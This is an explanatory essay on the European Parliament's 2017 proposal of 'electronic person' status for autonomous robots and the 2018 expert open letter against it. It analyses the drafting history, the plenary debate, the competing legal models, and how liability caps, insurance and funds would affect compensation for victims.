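# The European Parliament's 2017 proposal for "electronic persons" and the experts who opposed it

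## How the proposal was written and adopted, 2015 to February 2017

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to study, among other options, a new legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Such a robot would be an "electronic person" and would itself be responsible for making good any damage it caused. The Parliament was looking for ways to compensate people harmed by machines that learn and act with little human control. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics urged the Commission to reject the idea in an open letter, and the EU has never enacted it.

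### Persons, things and who pays

A natural person is a human being with legal rights and duties. A legal person is a non-human entity, such as a company, that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The law treats a robot as a thing, not as either kind of person, so anyone it hurts has to seek compensation from a human or a company.

Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian. Under fault-based liability, the pedestrian must show that somebody was careless, such as an owner who sent the robot out knowing its brakes were faulty. Under strict liability, the pedestrian need only show that the robot caused the injury. Product liability is a producer's strict liability for damage caused by a defect in its product. An EU law, Directive 85/374/EEC, had set common rules for it since 1985. Under those rules, the pedestrian had to prove the injury, the defect and that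 the defect caused the injury.

The Parliament cannot rewrite such rules by itself. In nearly every field, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law, which the Parliament and the Council of national governments then amend and adopt. The Parliament may request a proposal under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, but the Commission may decline if it gives its reasons. A resolution making such a request therefore does not bind courts, companies or robot owners.

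### The working group and its argument

On 20 January 2015 the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on the legal questions that robotics and AI raise, mainly to draft civil law rules. The group included members of the committees for industry, the internal market and employment. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Socialists and Democrats group, became rapporteur, the member who writes a committee's text and guides it through the Parliament. Her first version, the *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* of 31 May 2016 (Delvaux, 2016), acknowledged that any bill would have to come from the Commission and said that the Parliament wanted to "pave the way".

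The European Parliament set out its reasoning about liability in recitals Z to AI of the adopted text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Recitals are the lettered clauses that give the Parliament's grounds for the requests that follow. It began by observing that some robots now learn from experience and take "quasi-independent decisions". It defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control. It added that this autonomy is "of a purely technological nature", and its argument does not depend on robots having minds.

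The Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a simple tool of its maker, owner or user. The existing rules on fault work when a victim can trace the robot's act to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it. But a robot that learns from its own experience may behave in ways that nobody foresaw. In that case, the Parliament concluded, the traditional rules would not determine who has to pay. It thought product liability law would not solve the problem either, because it read the 1985 directive as covering only manufacturing defects and requiring the victim to prove them. A robot might leave the factory without a defect and learn dangerous behaviour in the customer's house. The result would be a liability gap, in which a machine causes harm and existing law lets the victim recover from no one. The Parliament saw a similar problem in contract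 law, with machines that choose their counterparties, negotiate terms and conclude deals.

The recitals do not fully support their conclusion. In recital AD, the Parliament accepted that the law could hold manufacturers, operators, owners or users strictly liable for what a robot does. Strict liability does not depend on foresight, so it can apply even when a robot's behaviour is unforeseeable. The recitals make a fair case that fault-based rules may fail and that the 1985 directive may be too narrow. A legislature could fix both problems by naming a human or a company that always pays, without changing the robot's legal status.

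### Six options, and a request that left one of them out

The paragraphs on liability, 49 to 59, open with a safeguard for victims. Outside property damage, a future law should not cut the type or amount of compensation merely because a non-human agent did the harm. The Parliament then suggested compulsory insurance covering everyone in the chain of responsibility, with a fund behind it for uninsured cases. In paragraph 59 it asked the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions" in its impact assessment, the study of likely effects that comes before a proposal, and gave six examples:

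- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would take out as car owners do;
- (b) a compensation fund with a wider purpose than paying where insurance does not;
- (c) limited liability, meaning a cap on what they can lose, for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into such a fund or jointly take out insurance;
- (d) a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot, and between a one-off fee and regular contributions;
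- (e) a registration number in an EU register, so that anyone dealing with a robot could look up its fund, the contributors and the limits on liability for property damage;
- (f) a specific legal status "in the long run", so that "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" could become electronic persons.

Electronic personhood is the last of the six options, and its wording is tentative. The adopted clause attaches one duty to the status, that of "making good any damage they may cause", and adds that electronic personality could "possibly" apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. The other five options do not require electronic persons. The resolution does not settle whether a fund with capped liability would actually pay victims.

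The Parliament's formal request, in paragraph 65, was for a directive that followed the recommendations in the annex. Those recommendations include compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund but not electronic persons, so the Commission could have followed the annex in full without creating that status. The annex also contains a code of conduct for robotics engineers, which was to treat "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents".

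### What the committee took out

The 2016 draft had gone much further. Six other committees gave opinions on it, and Parltrack, a website that compiles the Parliament's records, lists 926 amendments for the whole procedure. Delvaux tabled 19 of her own. In a 2016 study for the Parliament, the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans advised against the idea of electronic persons altogether. On 12 January 2017 the Legal Affairs Committee adopted a revised report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. That version, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), already contained the wording of paragraphs 53, 56 and 59(f) that the full Parliament adopted five weeks later. The important changes on liability all date from the committee stage.

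The most visible change concerned rights. Delvaux's draft had proposed electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including the duty to pay for damage. The committee removed the rights, kept the duty, and inserted "in the long run" and "possibly". It trimmed the recitals to match. The draft had asked whether robots were natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or needed a new category for "the attribution of rights and duties". The committee kept only a 

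question about existing categories and a possible new one. It also removed a passing reference to the day, "if ever", when robots become self-aware.

The draft's compensation fund would have paid victims first, but it would also have allowed financial operations "in the interests of the robot" (investments, donations, and payments to robots for their services). This would have come close to giving a robot its own estate. The committee deleted the provision along with the rights. The deletion left a gap in option (b) of the adopted resolution, which still describes a fund that would "not only" guarantee compensation but doesn't mention what else the fund would do.

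A third change weakened the plainest alternative to electronic persons by making strict liability optional, in the same round of editing that weakened electronic persons. Delvaux had wanted strict liability "as a rule", so that a victim would need to prove only the damage and its causal link to the robot. The committee instead asked the Commission to choose, after an in-depth evaluation, between strict liability and what the resolution calls a risk management approach. Under the risk management approach, the person who was in a position to minimise the risk and deal with its effects is liable, whether or not that person was negligent. The language came from amendments 314 and 315, listed on Parltrack, which describe the two approaches in almost exactly the words of the final paragraphs 54 and 55.

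The last change matters most to the proposal's logic. In paragraph 28 of the draft, Delvaux had written that the greater a robot's learning capability or autonomy, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be", while a longer "education" should increase the responsibility of the robot's "teacher". Under that rule, the humans around a highly autonomous robot would bear less responsibility, and the electronic person was the obvious candidate to take on the rest. The draft had therefore created part of the gap in responsibility that the new status was meant to close.

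The final paragraph 56 reverses the relationship, so that more autonomy and longer training both increase the trainer's responsibility. The committee also added that "at least at the present stage the responsibility must lie with a human". Amendment 324 would have placed responsibility "always" with a human and "never" with a robot. The compromise kept the principle of human responsibility but limited it to the present stage, which makes paragraph 56 compatible with paragraph 59(f).

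### The debate of 15 February 2017

In the explanatory statement to both versions of her report, Delvaux justified the clause on grounds of legal certainty. She wrote that producers and consumers needed to know who was responsible for a robot's actions and "eventually" what legal capacity or status robots had. She never presented the clause as a grant of rights. After the committee vote, she said in the European Parliament's press release *Robots* (2017) that a legal framework should ensure that robots "are and will remain in the service of humans".

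Delvaux opened the plenary debate in Strasbourg in the same spirit. The European Parliament's verbatim record is *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017), Hungarian for "Civil Law Rules on Robotics (debate)". She said in French that robots are not human beings and that there was no question of treating them as such. She named two options for liability, strict liability and risk management, and said the essential thing was to repair the damage. Neither Delvaux, in her opening speech, nor Carlos Moedas, the commissioner who answered for the Commission, mentioned electronic persons.

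Most of the other members who discussed electronic personhood disliked the idea. Some objected to creating a new category of person. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, called it "pure science fiction". Jiří Pospíšil, a Czech member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), said that European law had recognised only natural and legal persons since Roman times, and that adding a third kind was a revolutionary step that should not be taken so lightly. José Bové of the Greens said that the law of persons had until then covered only humans and groups of humans. Gilles Lebreton, of the nationalist Europe of Nations and Freedom group, appealed to the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain and the spiritual existence of the human person.

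The other objection was about money, as was the Parliament's own argument for the status. Lebreton also said that the status would free manufacturers and users of all responsibility, to the delight of powerful lobbies, and that the report should have stopped at compulsory insurance and a guarantee fund. Marijana Petir, a Croatian member of the EPP, likewise thought it would free producers and owners of responsibility. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, wanted a natural or legal person behind every decision of a robot, with no liability gaps. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, worried instead that electronic personality and strict liability would shift all responsibility onto robots or manufacturers, leaving the people who use robots with none.

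The sharpest exchange was between Arne Gericke, a German conservative, and Evelyn Regner, an Austrian Social Democrat. Gericke compared the report to a pulp novel and called the clause on electronic persons a "bioethical no-go". When he read the clause out, he left out the words "in the long run" and misidentified it as paragraph 56, which actually places responsibility on a human. Regner replied that many kinds of company have legal personality too, which was about as close as the debate came to a defence of the clause. She added that the report plainly treats robots as machines, and asked Gericke whether he had read it. He answered that he wanted to close any loophole that might let a car acquire legal personality and its manufacturer escape liability. Guillaume Balas, a French Socialist, defended the report as a whole, saying that it imposed nothing and only opened a discussion.

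### The vote and how people reported it

Opponents tried to remove the clause the next day. Parltrack lists a roll-call vote on two identical deletion amendments, numbered 8 and 13. It doesn't name the clause they would have deleted, but it was probably 59(f). Gericke had asked members to support amendments 4 to 8 immediately after attacking the idea of electronic persons. The votes for deletion also fit the speeches, with 16 French members of Lebreton's group, 12 German Greens and 7 Czech members of the EPP in favour. Most Social Democrats, including 21 of the 23 Germans who took part, voted to keep the text, and paragraph 59(f) remained unchanged.

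The plenary removed other parts of the text: a recital on taxing the work of robots, a call to debate a general basic income, and a seventh option in paragraph 59 that would have helped consumers claim compensation collectively. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*, Delvaux tweeted that she was disappointed by a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate".

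Published counts of the final vote differ. Agence Europe gives 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions, while Parltrack gives 451, 138 and 20. The large difference in abstentions makes a misprint unlikely. In both counts, votes in favour outnumbered votes against by more than three to one.

MEPs were voting on a whole resolution, with chapters on drones, care robots, data protection and jobs, so the majority is weak evidence of how many of them wanted electronic persons. The resolution asked the Commission to examine a status whose only stated content was a duty to pay damages, and the Parliament had no power to create that status itself. The common claim that it voted to give robots rights is therefore wrong. Even before the plenary, Genethique's *European Parliament*, an article on a bioethics website, asked in its title whether robots were to become "the equals of men". The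 claim does have a source in the 2016 draft, which included rights. After the committee deleted the word, there was still some reason to suspect that the status would involve rights, because an electronic person that has to pay damages must be able to own something to pay with.

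## The open letter of 2018 and the dispute over legal status

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, made the most detailed early objection to electronic persons in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a study that the Legal Affairs Committee had itself commissioned. She called the idea of legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". She recognised that Delvaux was not claiming that robots are conscious, and that the practical aim was to make them liable for damage.

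Nevejans's main argument is a dilemma. A company can act in law only because human beings act for it. If a human also stands behind the electronic person, the new status is the same kind of legal fiction, and Nevejans thought it absurd to build such an elaborate mechanism for so little result. If no human does, a machine without consciousness, feelings or will has to take part in legal life by itself. In 2016 she thought this was impossible and expected it to remain so for a long time. She read the draft as leaning towards removing the human, because it called for rules under which a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible for its acts.

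Nevejans's argument is weaker where a human acts for the robot. Humans act for companies too, and a company's legal status is still useful because it separates the company's money from its owners' money. Electronic personhood might do the same for a robot, though the dilemma doesn't show whether that would be good for victims. The argument is stronger where no human acts for the robot, because somebody has to receive the claim, instruct a lawyer and decide whether to settle, and no robot of 2016 could do that.

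In a May 2017 comment on Robohub, *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics*, Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, called personhood "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist". He understood why the question of liability had prompted the idea, but pointed out that the committee's own code of conduct treated humans as the responsible agents. He liked much of the rest of the draft report, including the call for a European robotics agency, and regretted that most news reports had focused on personhood.

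The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, adopted an opinion on AI on 31 May 2017. Robohub's *Livestream* (2017), an announcement from that day, predicted conflicting views on legal personality for robots, but the whole opinion passed by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, according to the Polish edition, EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017). In a later paper restating its adopted positions, EESC (2019) opposed any such status because it would "hollow out" the preventive effect of liability law, and warned of moral hazard, in which people take more risks when somebody else bears the cost.

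COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences of the EU, objected on moral grounds. In response to consultations after the resolution, it argued that responsibility requires a capacity for freedom, and that "Freedom is more than autonomy". But under strict liability, people and companies already have to pay damages without being found at fault, so a duty to pay need not imply moral responsibility. According to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. His objection is related to COMECE's but does not depend on a theory of freedom.

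### Nevejans organises the letter

In early 2018 the Commission was drafting its first AI strategy, and Nevejans feared it would adopt the Parliament's idea. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, Nevejans (2018) asked colleagues to sign a letter she had written "to fight against this drift" and had modelled on one of Elon Musk's. The signatories addressed the letter to Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker, among others, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*.

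Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*, reported on 11 April that 156 experts from 14 European countries had signed the open letter. They included Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, and Raja Chatila, a former president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. The count reached 257 by 8 June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). Company heads, lawyers, ethicists and health professionals signed alongside the roboticists. Supporters could add their names through a moderated website, so the total shows that the opposition was organised and broad, but not what share of experts agreed.

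Several signatories suspected that the status would benefit manufacturers. Sharkey told Delcker that it was "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". In TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018), Sanja Dogramadzi, who works on medical robots in Bristol, held the creators of AI solely responsible for what it does. She wanted principles for governing AI instead of a legal status for it.

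Delvaux answered on 13 April. Hansens reports in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that she complained the experts had read only part of her report, although some of them had contributed to the work behind it. She said that the Parliament had asked for a study of the status, and that she herself preferred the risk management approach. She had already told Delcker that the Parliament might conclude that electronic personality was "not a good idea". Although she had sponsored the clause, she was therefore defending the decision to study the status rather than the status itself. Her complaint has some force, but experts are entitled to oppose an option before officials have finished studying it.

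The letter's signatories first disputed the Parliament's picture of robots, which they thought reflected "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots" and a perception distorted by science fiction. That was a reasonable criticism of how people talked about robots in 2018. However, the Parliament had written "in the long run", and the limits of robots in 2018 cannot settle how the law should treat later ones. The signatories also made an argument that would apply to better machines. They called legal personality for a robot inappropriate "whatever the legal status model", and discussed three possible models.

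### Would a robot acquire human rights?

The signatories argued that if a robot's legal status followed the model of the natural person, the robot "would then hold human rights". They named the rights to dignity, integrity, remuneration and citizenship in the English text printed by Gizmodo Australia. They said this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.

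The Parliament had not proposed that model. Paragraph 59(f) attaches a duty to the status and mentions no rights. The letter's list resembles one in the 2016 study, where Nevejans asked whether robots would gain rights to dignity, equality or pay. She also asked whether a farm robot could demand leave, or a care robot could demand a salary before looking after an elderly patient. Those were fair questions about the 2016 draft, but the committee had deleted the passages that prompted them long before 2018.

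James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, told Gizmodo Australia that the argument was "circular and nonsensical", since it amounted to saying that human rights for robots would violate human rights. He said that if the signatories meant a robot's rights might conflict with those of humans, the same is true of all rights. Hughes agreed with them that robots at the time had no moral standing, but he didn't want to rule out rights for future ones. A participant in a Utrecht University seminar, writing on RENFORCE Blog, read the signatories more charitably, saying that they presumably feared robots' rights would restrict those of people and doubted that robots could share the history and philosophy that sustain human rights.

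The claim is too broad as a matter of law. The first protocol to the Convention protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", so companies already hold one of the Convention's rights. The signatories could have based a better argument on the protocol. If an electronic person counted as a legal person and owned the money set aside for its victims, it might be able to claim protection for that property against the state. The status could therefore bring a few rights even though the Parliament had mentioned none, but they would be the rights of a company, not citizenship or dignity.

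### Must humans stand behind a legal person?

An alternative was to treat the robot like a company. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that holding the manufacturer or owner liable would no longer work once machines were fully autonomous, and that robots should have some sort of personality "like companies have". This status would not mean that a robot was conscious or could marry another robot. Delcker traces this kind of personhood to the 13th century, when Pope Innocent IV granted it to monasteries.

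The signatories replied that a legal person has human beings behind it "to represent and direct it", and that a robot does not. This is the half of Nevejans's dilemma in which no human remains behind the robot. It is hard to reconcile with the signatories' view that humans can still be held liable for what robots do, which assumes that there are humans behind the robot. A legislature could also overcome the objection by requiring every electronic person to have a human representative. The signatories would then have to rely on the other half of the dilemma and show that the status was pointless.

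Legal personality can also be partial. Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, argues that the law could give software agents only the legal capacities their role requires. The Italian legal scholar Ugo Pagallo answered the letter directly in *Apples, oranges, robots* (2018). He observed that even companies do not all have the same rights, since most European companies, unlike American ones, have no privacy or political rights of their own.

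Pagallo's main distinction is between a legal person and an accountable agent. An accountable agent can create rights and obligations, for example by making a contract for somebody else, without being a legal person. Roman law classed enslaved people as things, yet they were crucial to trade and did business that bound others. The EU itself acted for almost two decades without legal personality. Pagallo thought the Parliament had left it unclear whether it wanted robots to be legal persons, accountable agents or both. He accused the signatories of a related confusion, because the reasons for refusing robots personhood do not show that robots cannot be agents.

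This is a good answer to the letter, but it does not support electronic persons. Pagallo thought scholars should not waste time on full personhood for robots unless AI systems could first be made accountable. He considered whether legal agency made sense to be an empirical question, and pointed to Japan's special zones for testing robots as one way to answer it.

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, disputes the premise that a legal person needs humans. He argues that US company law may already allow an entity with no human members. A founder would set up a limited liability company, write its operating agreement so that software makes the decisions, and then leave. Pagallo cites scholars who similarly suggest that an autonomous system could "inhabit" a company and so gain some features of legal personality. If Bayern is right, the signatories were wrong about at least one legal system.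 But his argument does little to support paragraph 59(f), because the EU has less reason to create a new kind of legal person if a robot can already act through an ordinary company.

### The trust and its Roman alternative

The remaining model was the trust, in which a trustee holds and manages property for somebody else's benefit. In the full letter, translated in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, the signatories objected that trusts were very complex and would not resolve the question of liability. They added that a trust would still need a human trustee to manage the robot.

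In an early article on AI personhood, the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether a machine could serve as a trustee. The Swansea legal scholar Lloyd Brown, in a recent article on generative AI, answers that it could not, because a trustee's duties require discretion and judgement. He would let AI help run a trust but not replace the trustee. This supports the signatories' premise that a trust needs a human trustee. However, that need is a drawback only if the aim is to do without humans. The Parliament wanted to compensate victims, and a human trustee could manage a fund for them while the robot remained legally a thing.

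Pagallo also objected that the signatories' list of models was incomplete. He mentioned registers of artificial agents, insurance policies and a modern version of the *peculium*, the money or property that the head of a Roman household granted to a slave or a son. In his view, the decisions of a slave or a robot should not ruin its master, and the people who deal with it need protection. None of these arrangements requires the robot to be a person. Pagallo's longer list therefore weakens both the letter's claim to have covered the possibilities and the case for electronic persons.

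### Could the EU create the status, and for which robots?

On 28 May 2018 researchers at Utrecht held a seminar prompted by the letter. Sybe de Vries asked whether the EU had the power to give robots legal personality. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU harmonise national laws to support the internal market. According to RENFORCE Blog, that article might one day serve as a legal basis, but an entirely new civil law regime for robots would be hard to achieve.

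A 2006 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice strengthens this doubt. The case concerned the European Cooperative Society, a form of organisation that the EU had created alongside the national ones. The Court held that adding a new legal form while leaving national laws unchanged was not harmonisation, so the EU had to use a different treaty article, which required the national governments to agree unanimously. An electronic person created directly by EU law would probably face the same requirement.

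The seminar also exposed problems with the Parliament's definition of autonomy. It is hard to say when a computer takes a decision. The writer on RENFORCE Blog gave the example of the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Even this program could be said to take decisions. The definition also requires independence from "external control or influence", but no robot is wholly independent, since somebody has to build it. Nevejans had warned the committee about the same phrase in 2016, noting that robots decide on the basis of external stimuli. Nevejans suggested deleting "or influence", but the Parliament kept the words.

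A legislature could avoid much of this difficulty by granting the status on registration, as it does with companies. It would still have to choose which robots to register, and the phrase "most sophisticated" gives little guidance. Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning added at the seminar that people could still trace the human involvement in robots' actions. The writer on RENFORCE Blog left convinced that the clause should have been based on much more thorough studies of robotics, and signed the letter.

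### The case from everyday dealings with AI

Some defenders of AI personhood use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" to determine when a machine takes decisions. Someone playing chess against a computer does best to treat it as a rational opponent that wants to win, because this predicts its moves, whether or not it really wants anything. Samir Chopra and Laurence White apply the idea to law. The essay *Tool or Colleague?* recounts that they would count software as an intentional agent if that is the best way to interpret and predict its behaviour. They see no obstacle to giving such agents legal personality, since the law already gives it to ships and corporations.

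Anna Beckers and Teubner start from the fact that people already use algorithms to finish emails, sell shares and drive cars, and that others respond to what the algorithm does. They argue that attributing an action to the algorithm in such an association "constitutes it as a person". This view is attractive because it needs no proof of consciousness and fits the experience of someone who deals with a trading program whose owner never sees the individual trades. Solum predicted in the 1990s that judges and juries would be sceptical of AI personhood, but that their scepticism might give way if people met AI with seemingly human intentions every day. Millions of people have since had conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude that come close to his description.

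*Tool or Colleague?* argues at length against this reasoning. It contrasts the defenders of AI personhood with Christopher Stone, who proposed in 1972 that trees and rivers should have legal rights. Stone treated legal standing as a device for people to put their own values into practice. The defenders of AI personhood, according to the essay, infer how the law must treat AI from how people interact with it. The essay also warns against mistaking unpredictability for autonomy, since a chatbot's answer may surprise its user without any will behind it.

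That warning applies to some of the Parliament's own reasoning. In its recitals, the Parliament said that the autonomy of robots "raises the question of their nature" and of a possible new legal category, and it relied heavily on robots' unforeseeable behaviour. Paragraph 59(f) is closer to Stone's approach, because there the Parliament considered legal status as a means to an end. Giving a robot legal status can be a useful way to compensate injured people even if the robot has no mind, provided that there is money to pay them.

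## Whether an electronic person would compensate victims

The practical argument for electronic persons starts from the problem that a victim may not know whom to sue. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian after a year in use. One company built the robot, another wrote the software that steers it, and several shops have rented it in turn and taught it their routes. The pedestrian can easily prove that she was injured, but she may be unable to prove whose work caused the injury, and each business can blame the others.

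Even opponents of the status accept that it can be hard to determine who is responsible for harm a robot causes. Nevejans conceded in 2016 that causes may be harder to establish when a robot learns by itself. She gave the example of an advertising robot that several shops hire in turn. Nobody may be able to say what each shop taught it. In *Robot, Inc* (2019), Wagner expects AI to unsettle how responsibility is divided between manufacturers and suppliers on one side and owners and users on the other.

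If the robot were an electronic person, the pedestrian could look up its registration number and claim against its fund. The companies could argue later about who should refill the fund. Quartz's *The case for considering robots people* includes an early version of this argument by the lawyer John Frank Weaver. He wanted a driverless car to be "a separate insurable being", which might pay victims sooner and protect owners from frivolous lawsuits.

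Andrea Bertolini, an Italian professor of private law, developed the argument further in a study for the European Parliament (2020). He rejected the idea that machines are persons by nature, but thought that legal personality might be useful for particular kinds of AI. It could give victims a single defendant when many firms contribute to one product, such as an expert system that gives professional advice. Registration could reveal who has an interest in a program that trades shares. Bertolini also thought that separating a robot's assets from its owner's would be better for claimants than a legal maximum on damages. Separation would probably protect the robot's assets from the owner's other creditors. If the delivery company went bankrupt, its bank could not take the robot's fund, and the pedestrian could still claim from the fund.

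### Is there a liability gap?

According to RENFORCE Blog, the signatories of the open letter rejected the assumption that no human could be held liable for self-learning robots. Euronews (2018) quoted them as calling the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They thought the Parliament understood unpredictability only superficially. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had no part in the letter, told Gizmodo that unpredictable behaviour was not new. "Your cat makes autonomous decisions, too", she said, but nobody holds the cat legally responsible.

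Bertolini agreed with the signatories on this point. In his study for the European Parliament, he wrote that there is no responsibility gap, because there is always a human who designed the machine, chose to use it or taught it. If a designer lets a machine keep learning unsupervised after its sale, when supervised learning would have been safer, the law can fairly hold the designer liable for that choice.

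This shows that a legislature can always find somebody who ought to pay, but not that a victim can prove a case against that person. Under fault-based rules, a pedestrian who knows of five possible defendants but cannot prove that any of them was careless will recover nothing. Strict liability for one named party would solve her problem, and better evidence would reduce it. In paragraph 12 of the 2017 resolution, the European Parliament itself wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records their transactions and the logic behind their decisions. The annex would also give investigators access to source code when they need it after an accident. Both measures would help victims find the human at fault, which would weaken the case for paragraph 59(f).

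The signatories' view of what machines can do is now outdated. AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, and a company often builds its agent on another company's model and connects it to tools from several more. When such an agent causes a loss, the mistake may lie in the model, the company's instructions, a tool or the user's request, so fault is harder to prove than the signatories suggested. But somebody still runs each agent, pays for its computing and can keep a log of what it does.

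The signatories' legal point is weakest where somebody runs an agent anonymously and the victim cannot find out who that person is. Making the agent an electronic person would not help much in that case, because an owner hiding from victims is unlikely to register the agent and pay into its fund. A general fund for uninsured losses, which the Parliament suggested in paragraph 58, would be more useful.

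### Who would put money into the robot?

A robot could compensate victims only if somebody gave it money, and the people best placed to do so are the ones who would otherwise be liable. In 2017, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made this problem central to their case against electronic persons. They expected people to use the status to avoid liability, and to design robots for activities with a high legal risk.

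The main precedent Bryson and her co-authors cited was the International Tin Council, an organisation of states with its own legal personality. The Council ran up debts while trying to control the world tin market and could not pay them when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors sought the money from the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords found no rule that would let them recover it. Courts can sometimes "pierce the veil" and hold the people behind a legal person liable, but they seldom do so, and it is harder with an unfamiliar kind of entity. Bryson and her co-authors added that a robot might have nobody directing it after its creation, which would leave nobody behind it to hold liable. Courts can also imprison some people who cannot pay, but prison would do little to a robot.

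Accident victims, unlike the Tin Council's creditors, do not choose whom they deal with, so the precedent if anything understates the danger to them. However, a legislature that created electronic persons could require a minimum fund and decide in advance when victims may sue the owner. Bryson and her co-authors accepted that very careful planning might make robots accountable, but they doubted that a starting fund would be enough, because the money could easily be withdrawn.

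Supporters of the status have answers to some of these objections. Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, describe a proposal to let robots hold assets so that courts could fine them as they fine companies. They also report the argument that limiting people's liability for unpredictable machines would encourage innovation, as it did with companies. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can split up to solve particular problems. For example, they propose making AI contracting easier by creating an "individual" that others can sanction.

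That is more convincing for contracts than for accidents. A business can check an AI agent's fund before dealing with it and refuse if the fund is too small, but an accident victim has no such opportunity. In a 2019 passage that Bertolini quotes, a group of experts advising the Commission pointed out that giving electronic persons funds "would amount to putting a cap on liability". The experts expected claimants to try to pierce the "electronic veil" in response.

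### An invented example

A warehouse robot might be an electronic person with a fund of €200,000 and an owner whose liability is limited to that fund. If the robot started a fire that destroyed €1,000,000 of a neighbour's property, the neighbour would collect €200,000 and lose the other €800,000.

The cap also affects what the owner does before any fire. Suppose the risk of such a fire is 1% a year, and a precaution costing €5,000 a year would remove it. An owner who is liable for everything, and can pay, faces an expected cost of 1% of €1,000,000, or €10,000 a year, so this owner takes the precaution. The owner with the cap faces an expected cost of only 1% of €200,000, or €2,000 a year, and does not take it. The neighbour then bears the other €8,000 of expected yearly damage. An owner who looks only at expected cost would take the precaution only if the fund were larger than €500,000.

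Darling had this sort of effect in mind when she told Gizmodo that electronic personhood "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers". Wagner's *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018) opposed strict liability for users because it would move the cost of accidents away from manufacturers, who control the safety features, and because letting users recover the money from manufacturers afterwards would be wasteful. His objection applies equally to an electronic person whose fund comes from its owner, since the owner would pay for accidents even if only the manufacturer could make the robot safer.

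The example is slightly unfair to electronic persons, because ordinary companies have limited liability too. A small firm with only €200,000 has the same weak reason to prevent a €1,000,000 fire, whether or not its robot is an electronic person. The neighbour might be better off with an electronic person if the alternative were an uninsured owner with no money. Electronic personhood does most harm when the owner is rich, because it protects money that the neighbour could otherwise claim.

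### What compulsory insurance changes

If the law requires insurance that covers the full €1,000,000, the insurer pays the neighbour's whole loss even if the owner has no money. The owner's incentive to prevent the fire then depends on how the insurer sets the premium. If the insurer can check that the owner has taken the precaution, it can reduce the yearly premium by about €10,000, so the owner will spend €5,000 on the precaution. If it charges every owner the same, the precaution saves the owner nothing, and the owner has less incentive to take it than under the cap.

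Compensation funds have the same weakness, because the one-off fee in option (d) of paragraph 59 is charged when a robot goes on the market and cannot reflect how carefully the owner maintains it afterwards. The amount of cover also matters, since a compulsory policy that paid only €200,000 would leave the neighbour €800,000 short unless the owner remained liable for the rest.

### Injured people and damaged property

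The example involves only property because Delvaux wanted to cap only property claims. Paragraph 31(c) of the European Parliament's 2016 draft would have let owners and manufacturers limit their liability for damaged property to the amount in the robot's fund, with other types of damage "not being subject to such limits". If the fire had also burned the neighbour, he could have claimed for his injuries in full.

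The committee later removed that distinction from the option on limited liability. But paragraph 52 of the adopted resolution still protects the size of injured people's claims for all harm other than property damage, though it doesn't provide money to pay them. If the robot owes the neighbour €1,000,000 for his burns and nobody else is liable, he can win a judgment for the full amount but collect only €200,000. He would receive the rest only if an insurer, a company or a human had to pay it.

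The Parliament also left it unclear whether paragraph 52 covers purely financial losses. A trading program can ruin somebody financially without damaging property in the ordinary sense. Read literally, the paragraph covers that victim too, but the Parliament may have been thinking only of injuries.

### Zucca on many entities and one model

Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca treats personhood as a way to separate assets and limit liability. He asks when personhood is compatible with efficient care, which roughly means taking every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

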